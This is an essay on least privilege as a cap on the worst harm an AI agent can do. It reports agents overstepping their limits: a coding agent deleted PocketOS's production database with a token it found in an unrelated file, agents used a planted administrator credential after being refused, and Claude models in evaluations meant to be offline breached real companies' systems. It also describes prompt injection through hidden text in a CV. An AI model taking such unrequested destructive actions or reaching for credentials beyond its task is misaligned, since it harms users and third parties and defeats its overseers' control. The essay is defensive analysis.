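# Least privilege as a limit on the worst harm an AI agent can do

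## What a severity cap is and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, with little or no human direction between steps. The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as reading a database, sending email, running commands or moving money. Least privilege is a computer security principle, about fifty years old, that a program or user should get only the permissions needed for its job. A permission here is an action that a system directly allows.

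A severity cap is an upper limit on the harm an agent could cause, based on what the agent can reach rather than on how anyone expects it to behave. An agent with no route to the payroll database cannot delete it, whether the failure comes from a software bug, a misread instruction, a stranger's planted message or a goal that nobody intended. Such a limit is hazard-agnostic, meaning that it holds whatever the cause of the failure, known or unknown. Security engineers often call a closely related quantity the "blast radius".

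*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts least privilege first among its principles for agents, for much the same reason: narrow permissions limit the impact of an agent that misbehaves or that an attacker has compromised. But a short list of permissions isn't enough to establish an accurate upper limit on harm, and most of the difficulties are older than language models.

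### Risk and the unfinished list

Engineers commonly describe risk as likelihood times severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst answers them in a table that lists each scenario with its probability and damage, and the whole table is the risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to "probability times consequence", because multiplying can give the same result for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They drew a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering more than that. The curve starts at the probability of any damage at all and ends at the maximum possible damage.

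The table's weak point is its column of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick responded to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. The criticism was that no finite analysis can cover the infinite list of possible scenarios, so a sceptic will keep worrying about whatever is missing. They accepted this and added a row called "other", whose probability the analyst estimates from the evidence, including the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet. This makes the table logically complete, but the analyst must also estimate the row's damage, which is hard to do for events nobody has thought of.

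They also replied to the sceptic, fairly, that the list of possible failures is incomplete for every alternative to a reactor too, so incompleteness alone is not enough to decide whether to build one. The same is true of agents, because the clerk or old script that an agent replaces could also fail in ways that nobody wrote down.

In his keynote *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, 37 years later, Garrick (2018) still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, including in nuclear power. He thought the cause was habit more than ignorance, because analysts know how to do more complete assessments but regulations do not require them.

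*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that listing every hazard of an AI system before operation is infeasible, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only in tests that resemble deployment. There is also no agreement on what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks, for example, whether goal misspecification, where a system pursues a goal its designers described badly, is always a hazard or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

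Practice seems to lag as well. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a similar gap in a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The company worked from three threat models, sabotage of code, of research and of decisions, but gave no argument that the list was complete.

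When CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with partner agencies from four other countries, it named "emergent behaviors" among the new risks. This category is like the "other" row in a risk table, covering things nobody can list yet. A severity cap would supply the row's missing damage figure, because even an unforeseen event can do no more harm than the agent's reach allows.

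### Eight principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a version of the completeness problem for large computers shared by many people. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because someone must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. In penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had gained unauthorized access to information every time. Instead of a proof, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience.

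Two of these principles concern the gate's quality. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because flaws in a gate do not show up in normal use and somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line. Open design means that security depends on keeping keys and passwords secret, never on hiding the design.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval. For an agent, a single check at login would not be enough. Each tool call would need its own check, including calls the agent makes while recovering from an error.

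Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to detect, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to refuse something legitimate, and the user soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that excludes access tends to let something through unnoticed. The default also helps with setting a severity cap, because a list of what an agent may do is finite and an analyst can check each item. If the list instead covers what the agent may not do, anything left off it is allowed, and the analyst is again relying on an unfinished list of hazards.

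Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch systems work this way. A company applies the same rule when it requires a staff member to confirm any large payment that an agent proposes. Least common mechanism means that users share as little machinery as possible, because every shared piece is a potential path for information between them. Two agents with separate accounts and one shared notes folder have such a path. Psychological acceptability means that protection is easy enough for the people who set the limits to apply it correctly as a matter of routine. Someone who must translate a simple wish into an unfamiliar specification language will make errors. A busy developer may well set an agent's access on a settings page, and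 that developer's errors then determine the agent's actual limits.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. They presented this mainly as a way to reduce the severity of harm, because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also makes improper uses of privilege less likely, because fewer privileged programs interact, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

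People now expect more of least privilege than "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" claims for it. The paper says the principle limits damage from accidents and errors, without mentioning attackers, and discusses deception under a separate principle, separation of privilege. It sets no upper bound on the damage. It says its eight principles together "tend to reduce" the number and seriousness of flaws, and it describes them as warnings, not absolute rules. A severity cap is therefore a stronger claim than the paper makes. Least privilege can set a bound only if complete mediation and fail-safe defaults are also in place and working.

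Agents also make the principle harder to apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why: an agent is valuable because it can improvise, which tempts developers to hand it a broad set of tools and keys at the start. The paper separates five levels at which someone has to draw the line:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has picked
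- which recipient, file or amount it may pass to the tool
- how much data comes back
- what a sub-agent inherits

A rule that allows an agent to use email determines only which tool the agent sees. Tighter limits can cause false refusals, delay and extra work for users. The paper recommends that developers measure these effects alongside the share of attacks prevented, and it notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

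### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Even if a developer has drawn all those lines well, the resulting list of permissions may still understate what the agent can do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the things it can directly access, while its authority covers everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice can send Bob messages and sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission, and no rule of the system has been broken.

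They thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder had meant least permission or least authority, and they saw an enormous difference between the two. The 1975 paper leans towards permission, at least in emphasis. Saltzer and Schroeder say that they concentrate on direct access, but they concede that there seems to be no conceptual reason to separate it from indirect access, and they call the separation perhaps the chief defect of their approach.

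The Unix commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy one file to another, but they need different amounts of authority. `cp` receives two file names and must open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user could name. With `cat`, the user's shell opens the two files first and passes along two open channels, which are all `cat` needs. (On ordinary systems, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, even though it doesn't need it.) An agent with a general key to a payments account is like `cp`. If a trusted program has already tied the agent's tool to one order, the agent is closer to `cat`.

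Authority is harder to determine than permission because it depends on how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro therefore settle for a conservative bound. They look only at which programs can reach which others, assume the worst about how they all behave, and accept an answer of "no" or "maybe". *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, describes the strictest case, in which a group of programs has no path to the rest of the system, so nothing inside the group can gain access to anything outside it. (The paper uses "authority" more narrowly, for a program's ability to access a resource.) An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can tighten the bound. For a severity cap, it is sensible to assume the worst about the agent and rely on known behaviour only for the simple programs that restrain it. Even that calculation can become hard when there are many tools.

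Users often gain authority they were not given through a program that acts on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's.

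A language model is inherently a deputy of this sort. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling the screening model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. David C argues that the same fix won't work here, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed, so developers should judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and should focus on deterministic limits outside the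 model.

That advice describes a severity cap without using the term. It also extends Saltzer and Schroeder's sentence about accidents to deliberate attacks. If an outsider may be steering the agent, its good record in tests is weak evidence about the worst harm it could do.

An agent can reach more than software. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, use the word "affordance" for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its present setting. Examples include internet access and a person looking at a monitor. The word is useful because it covers that person, who has no entry in any permission table.

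Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its present affordances from what it could do after using them to get more. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find a calculator. They worry more about a very capable system whose only outlet is a terminal that researchers read, because it might persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. Counting only the affordances a system starts with would miss this risk, so they want an audit before any change that expands those affordances.

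Parisel (2026) has similar worries and concludes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is not enough for agents, because they can combine, approve and amplify permissions across systems. This objection is sound against least permission, but least authority already covers such combinations, at least in principle. The remaining practical question is whether anyone has counted them.

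### The cap and its inequality

The definition can now be exact. Call one use of an agent a run, from launch to shutdown, together with the later effects of what it did. Let R be the set of all states of the world that the agent could bring about in that run with its authority. Let H(s) be the harm in state s, and zero if nothing went wrong. The severity cap C is the greatest harm over all the states in R:

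C = max H(s), over every s in R

Let F stand for any failure whatever, meaning any run that ends in some harm. Runs without a failure add nothing to the expected harm, so

E[H] = P(F) × E[H given F]

Every failure ends somewhere in R. No state in R is worse than C, and an average of numbers that never exceed C cannot exceed C either. Hence

E[H] ≤ P(F) × C

Expected harm per run is at most the probability of any failure times the cap, C. This bound doesn't require a list of the kinds of failure. An analyst who has a table of scenarios can check this by replacing the damage in every row with C. The expected harm summed over the rows cannot fall, and it becomes C times the total probability. Splitting or merging rows doesn't change that total. A scenario the analyst forgot is still included in F, the event that any failure occurs.

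Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows the same result graphically. On linear axes, the expected harm is the area under the curve, and the curve fits inside a rectangle whose height is P(F), the probability of any damage, and whose width is C, the maximum possible damage. Kaplan and Garrick's warning about products still applies, so it is better to report both numbers than only their product.

Estimates of P(F) may be unreliable. P(F) covers failures of every kind, but a failure rate from tests covers only the failures that the tests could provoke, so the estimate can also be incomplete. A past failure rate is even less informative when an attacker is searching for weak spots. The cautious choice is to set P(F) to 1, which leaves E[H] ≤ C. This bound is crude, but it requires no knowledge of the agent's inner workings.

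The bound can also be very loose. If nearly every failure costs $20 and the worst conceivable one costs $100,000, P(F) × C is almost useless for estimating losses in an ordinary month, but it helps in deciding whether to let the agent run at all with access that could lead to a $100,000 loss.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies a related limit to delegation, where one agent hands part of its job to another. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a budget, which the system updates before each action. An agent's "maximal blast radius" is the set of resources within its scope whose individual scores fit within its remaining budget. The paper proves that a delegate's blast radius never exceeds its parent's, because the scope can only narrow and the remaining budget can only shrink. The usefulness of this result depends on how accurate the scores are. Whoever runs the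 infrastructure assigns them resource by resource, and two resources may do far more harm together than the sum of their scores indicates.

### Three conditions

A severity cap holds only if three things are true:

- Something outside the agent enforces the limits, whatever the agent does.
- The analyst has counted the agent's full authority, direct and indirect.
- The analyst has put a full value on the harm within that authority.

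An incomplete count of authority makes R too small, so R may leave out the real worst case. With an incomplete valuation, R is right, but H is too low for a state the analyst did foresee. Both errors are hard to notice afterwards because the arithmetic looks fine.

Failed enforcement can do more damage to the argument, because it adds a term. If the limits sometimes give way, then

E[H] ≤ P(F) × C + (expected harm from runs in which the limits fail)

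and C does not bound the added part. Here the list of hazards returns, since someone has to consider how the gate itself might break. The exchange is still a good one in many cases. A gate can be a few hundred lines of fixed code that people can read and test, which nobody can say of a large language model. Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism matters for exactly this reason. They also warned that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms, especially those that seem logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

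One common answer is to nest several limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence of a sandbox around the process, then isolated files, restricted network access, limits on the rate of calls, and a cap on spending. It cites Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, whose "full-auto" mode it describes as acceptable because the sandbox guarantees bounded damage. That guarantee depends on all three conditions. According to the paper, a tighter sandbox also leaves the agent able to do less, and the main difficulty is finding the tightest one that still permits the job.

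### An invented example: the support agent

This example and its figures are invented. An online shop runs an agent that answers customers. The agent can read 2,000 customer records, pay refunds from a balance of $5,000, and email any customer. The payment service rejects any refund that exceeds the remaining balance. Each run lasts one working day.

The cap on direct losses is $5,000 a day. It holds whether the agent adds a zero to a refund by mistake, a customer's message contains a prompt injection, or the model has learned to refund everyone who complains. If the agent fails on 1% of days, the expected direct loss is at most 0.01 × $5,000, or $50 a day. If the shop doesn't know the failure rate, it still knows that a day's direct loss will not exceed $5,000.

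The other two tools let the agent read customer records and email customers. Reading records alone discloses nothing to outsiders, and email alone can't disclose information the agent doesn't have. Together, they let the agent send any customer's record to any other customer, one of whom may be the attacker. This is called composition, where separately permitted actions combine to have an effect that none has alone. Email can also influence the people who read it. For example, a message from the shop's own address will persuade some customers to send an overdue payment to a new account.

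| What the agent could bring about | Worst case within reach | Invented value | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong people | The whole balance | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Records in strangers' hands | 2,000 records | $50 each | $100,000 |
| Customers who pay a fraudster | 2,000 customers | $100 each | $200,000 |

The total is $305,000, or 61 times the direct cap. The three rows are not equally reliable. The payment service enforces the $5,000 limit. The count of 2,000 records is firm, but the price assigned to each record is uncertain. The last row is not a cap, because the $100 per customer is a guess about human behaviour and nothing in the system stops a frightened customer from sending $3,000.

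Some harms are hard to express in money, such as a violent former partner obtaining someone's address. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage by using a set of quantities instead of one sum. The shop could do the same and state its exposure as $5,000, 2,000 records, and 2,000 people whom the agent can write to, which is less tidy than a single total of $305,000 but more accurate.

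The cap also doesn't account for harm by omission, since an agent that wrongly refuses every valid refund never touches the balance. Nor does it account for how long a fault lasts. If the shop's finance software tops the balance up to $5,000 each morning, the cap applies per day, and a fault that nobody notices for 250 working days could cost $1.25 million.

The shop can reduce most of this by showing the agent only the record of the customer whose request is open, which cuts the exposure from 2,000 records to one per request, and by replacing free-form email with fixed templates. David C passes on a simple rule that goes further: a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. Customers cannot pay themselves refunds, so a strict reading of the rule would also stop the agent from paying one while it processes a customer's message. A separate program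 or a member of staff would then have to check the order and release the money, which would bring back some of the work the agent was meant to save.

Even the $5,000 figure depends on the scope of the credential the agent uses to pay refunds, which the list of tools does not show and the shop's owner may never have checked. A credential is a key that proves to the payment service that its holder may act, and its scope is the set of actions and resources for which it is valid. If the key that pays refunds can also raise the balance or charge a stored card, the worst case is whatever that key allows.

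## The PocketOS deletion: a credential that allowed more than its owner thought

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which held its customers' bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

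Most of the public evidence comes from two interested parties. Jer Crane gave the founder's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a day after the deletion, when his data was still missing and he had already contacted lawyers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery. The two accounts agree on the main events but not on the tokens or the backups.

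### Nine seconds

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk that stores a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token (a long string of characters that serves as a credential) that would allow the deletion, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.

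The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The request contained the `volumeDelete` operation, the volume's ID, and the token. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production data and Railway's backups of it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

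The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised readers to be skeptical of the details, since some of them come from the chatbot itself. Accounts also differ on the order of events. In Crane's, the agent planned the deletion and then looked for a token, while *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses AI losses for insurers, describes an agent that came across the token while searching the code for a way forward. The severity cap is the same in both versions, because the token was within the agent's reach.

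### What came back

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered the deleted data, according to a post by Crane on Monday 27 April. Tom's Hardware quoted the post in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) and described the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. However, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". *Engineering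 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, still states that the backups could not be recovered. These two accounts are probably out of date, since both parties confirm the recovery. The OECD's 30-hour figure may come from Crane's post, where it is the time he had been waiting when he wrote, not the length of the outage.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on whether the backups were ever gone. Crane thought they had disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) attributes the recovery to the provider's own backups.

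PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call and asked Railway for any surviving copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently. A careful analyst would therefore have treated permanent loss as the worst case before 24 April.

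### Two caps for one token

Crane judged the token by its purpose. Railway's software judged it by its scope.

| | Cap inferred from the purpose | Cap from the real scope |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Add or remove a domain | Anything the account holder could do through the API |
| Resources | The domains of the company's services | Everything in the account, including production |
| Worst case | Customers cannot reach the site until someone puts the domain back | The production database and its backups are gone |

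Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known this. He complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, an account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to a single environment in one project. A reply in an older Railway forum thread, *API key with restricted scope?*, confirms that project tokens already worked with the API.

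So Crane overstated his case, but he was partly right. These tokens differ in which resources they can reach, and the documentation lists none that permits only domain changes. If PocketOS needed the token for production domains, even the narrowest type would have had to cover the production environment, and would presumably still have let the agent delete a volume there.

Railway's software enforced the token's scope exactly, which met the previous section's first condition for a severity cap. The second condition, a full count of the agent's authority, was not met. Nobody had given the agent permission to touch production, but it could read a file containing a key that gave access to production.

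A record free of incidents would not have revealed that the credential allowed more than its owner thought. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who ran coding agents without approving each command, on machines with credentials that gave access to production. Two of the agents deleted production tables while debugging. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not class the deletions as security incidents, even though the agents' access was dangerous.

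### How credential limits work

A token for managing domains needs limits on both the resources it covers and the operations it allows. Railway comes closer to this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user sign in and grant an application limited access. The user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the application gets viewer, member or admin access.

Forbidding an operation reduces the worst harm an agent can do only if no permitted operation does the same damage. Kaya and colleagues tested this with small open-weight models on nine database systems. They compared default access with a least-privilege setup based mostly on each vendor's documentation. The setup generally blocks commands that remove or empty a whole table but still lets the agent delete individual rows. On Valkey, where nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, the share of trials with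 lost original records fell from 11.1% to zero. On PostgreSQL it stayed at 4.9%, because most losses came from commands the setup still allowed. When PostgreSQL blocked the agent from dropping or emptying a table in one task, the agent deleted rows from that table instead in 6 of 36 trials.

Credentials can also be limited by how long they last. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked even though the file holding it had been forgotten. Access tokens that applications obtain through Railway's OAuth sign-in expire after one hour, after which they give an agent no additional access. But until a token expires, an agent can use it to do anything its scope allows, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The one-hour limit also does little to limit an agent that can read the refresh token, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens.

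If each environment has its own credentials, an agent working on staging can at worst destroy staging. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar separation by rebuilding a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr. In one version, the software's tests used the production database, and current models wiped it in about half of the sessions. In the other, the tests used a temporary database, and the production database survived all 15 sessions. Across 108 such rebuilds, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the reported hazard present and in at most 1% without it. However, each comparison removed only the reported hazard, so the low figure does not guarantee safety from unreported ones.

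Separate credentials also fail if the production key is on the same machine. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table, and agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. The rate is low because few agents came across the credential. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These rates are weak evidence about larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but limits on any agent's own account cannot stop it from using someone else's. In 127 trials of another task, agents guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the databases refused them every time.

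Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote server for AI tools, where the user signs in through a browser and no token stays on disk for an agent to find. But for a coding agent in a user's terminal, Railway itself recommends its command-line program, which saves a login session on that machine. A stricter design would put the key in a small separate program that accepts only two commands, add a domain and remove a domain. The agent could send either command but could not read the key.

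All of this is extra work, which people tend to skip. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's "path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the job required. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability is meant to prevent this kind of error.

### A backup within the same reach

Because the backups were on the same volume as the database, the deletion could have lost three months' work rather than causing only a short disruption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the defect as one credential that could reach "resources that were expected to fail independently". The shared storage also violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, because one command could delete both the database and its backups.

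An agent that deletes data can permanently destroy at most what was written since the newest usable copy it cannot reach. As far as Crane knew that Saturday, his newest usable copy was three months old. If another company had held a nightly copy, under a credential that appeared nowhere on the agent's machine, he could have permanently lost at most about one day of data. This limit does not include the harm from the outage itself.

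The weakness was publicly known. Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quoted the day after the deletion. A customer, tlonny, had also raised the problem on the forum before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. An owner who knew that the token could delete the volume, but trusted the backups, would still have underestimated the harm. That would have broken the third condition for a severity cap as well as the second.

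Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide still lists the same limitation and recommends regular offsite copies, suggesting a separate storage bucket at Railway or elsewhere. An agent with an account-wide Railway token may well be able to reach a bucket at Railway, so only a copy stored outside Railway is clearly separate.

Kaya and colleagues describe a similar loss in February 2026, when a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud together with its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. As at PocketOS, the agent could not reach the copy that saved the data.

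### What an undo changes

Railway had long given people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in its dashboard, but its API had no such delay. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that deletion requests through the API would still succeed, but that it would now keep the data for 48 hours before destroying it.

This lowers the cap on harm without removing any permission. The same token can still send the same request, but the worst result is now an outage that someone can end if they act in time. The outage can still be serious. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is "effectively frozen" during the 48 hours, so its owner cannot keep using it.

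The undo also has to cover every way the data could be lost. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, suggests that the grace period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. An agent with the database password could overwrite the rows without deleting the volume. An analyst would also have to check that no call with the same token can end the 48-hour grace period early, and that somebody will notice the loss in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a team that left on Friday afternoon for a long weekend would return after the grace period had ended.

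Kaya and colleagues measured how often an automatic undo can restore what agents destroy. Apache Cassandra, one of the nine database systems they tested, takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. With default access, agents destroyed protected rows there in 62 of 432 trials, and the recovery procedure restored them every time. ClickHouse can restore a table for 480 seconds after it is dropped but cannot undo most other deletions. There, recovery reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17. The researchers ran the recovery within seconds of the mistake, so these results are close to the best case.

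Restoring an application's data does not always undo a mistake's other effects. When a scripted mistake created a new administrator account on MySQL or MariaDB, the account was still there after the data was restored. Some harms cannot be undone at all, such as an agent sending customer records to a stranger, because no provider can delete the stranger's copy.

### The agent's failure or the infrastructure's

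The agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, using a key from an unrelated file and ignoring written rules against destructive commands. One could blame the agent and conclude that the remedy is a better model, and models do differ. In the database experiments with default access, between 1.5% and 8.1% of trials ended in the permanent loss of original records, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues found that the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 of their rebuilt incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

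A better model lowers P(F), the probability of a failure, but does not change C, the cap on harm. Crane was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, and the model's good record elsewhere did not reduce what the token allowed.

The case against the infrastructure is stronger if the aim is to limit the worst harm. The customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier described the mistake as their own and mentioned no agent, yet the same call did the same damage. Narrower tokens, delayed deletion and an independent backup would have helped in both cases, and none of them requires predicting whether a person or a model will make the mistake.

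PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it kept a powerful token where its agent could read it. But Crane says Railway did not warn him how much access the token gave when he created it, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right scope obvious. However the blame is divided, the limit on the harm the agent could do with the token is the same.

Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That may be true of this API call, but fixing each call only after it has caused a disaster still relies on an incomplete list of hazards. A limit on harm that is meant to hold for any failure has to start from the credentials. Someone has to find every key the agent could read, look up everything each key allows, and assume the agent will use it in the worst way.

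The agent's behaviour matters most where the job requires dangerous access. An agent that corrects car rental bookings must be able to change bookings, and restricting its token can't block wrong corrections without also blocking right ones. The agent's owner can limit how many bookings it may change in an hour and keep the old versions where it can't access them, but within those limits the number of wrong bookings depends on the model.

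## Test environments that reached the internet: a network limit that was assumed

At PocketOS, Railway's software enforced the token's scope exactly, but the owner was wrong about the scope. In a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026, the testers relied on a network limit that did not exist. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to have no internet connection. By 18 September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents. All four developers had used test environments run by the same small security company, Irregular.

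### A closed network that was open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises. A model plays a hacker and tries to retrieve hidden data, the "flag", from a fictional company's machines. Developers run such tests before release to learn what a model could do for an attacker, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic calls this "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

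The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had a live connection, and neither company knew. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

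With the network closed, the set R of states that the agent could bring about contains little more than damage to fictional machines, which Irregular could rebuild, so the severity cap C is close to zero. With the network open, R includes whatever a skilled hacker with no filters could do to any system on the public internet, and nobody can put a sensible figure on C. The low cap was never in force, because the prompt only described the network limit and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

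Anthropic says the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive systems or customer data, and that barrier apparently held. It limited Anthropic's own exposure but not that of third parties. An analyst who valued only the developer's assets would have found a low cap on harm even with the internet connection open. That analysis would fail the third condition, which is to value the harm in full.

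### What happened, and for how long

Anthropic judged the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 to be the most serious of the three. In four runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a later assessment, published on 9 September, that the model also deleted records.

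In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, which lost credentials and had further systems breached as a result. Mythos 5 had no prior information that the company existed. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

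On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests and began reviewing old transcripts. It identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

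Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, it found another set of runs with access, including a fourth incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the earlier estimate of three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no other case as severe.

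The missed incident shows a difficulty with checking a limit after the fact. To search for breaches, Anthropic first had to decide which runs could have reached the internet. It got part of that list wrong, which left the review with the same kind of gap as the tests themselves.

### The cause changed, the remedy did not

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and seemed to mistake real systems for parts of the exercise. In September it said it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

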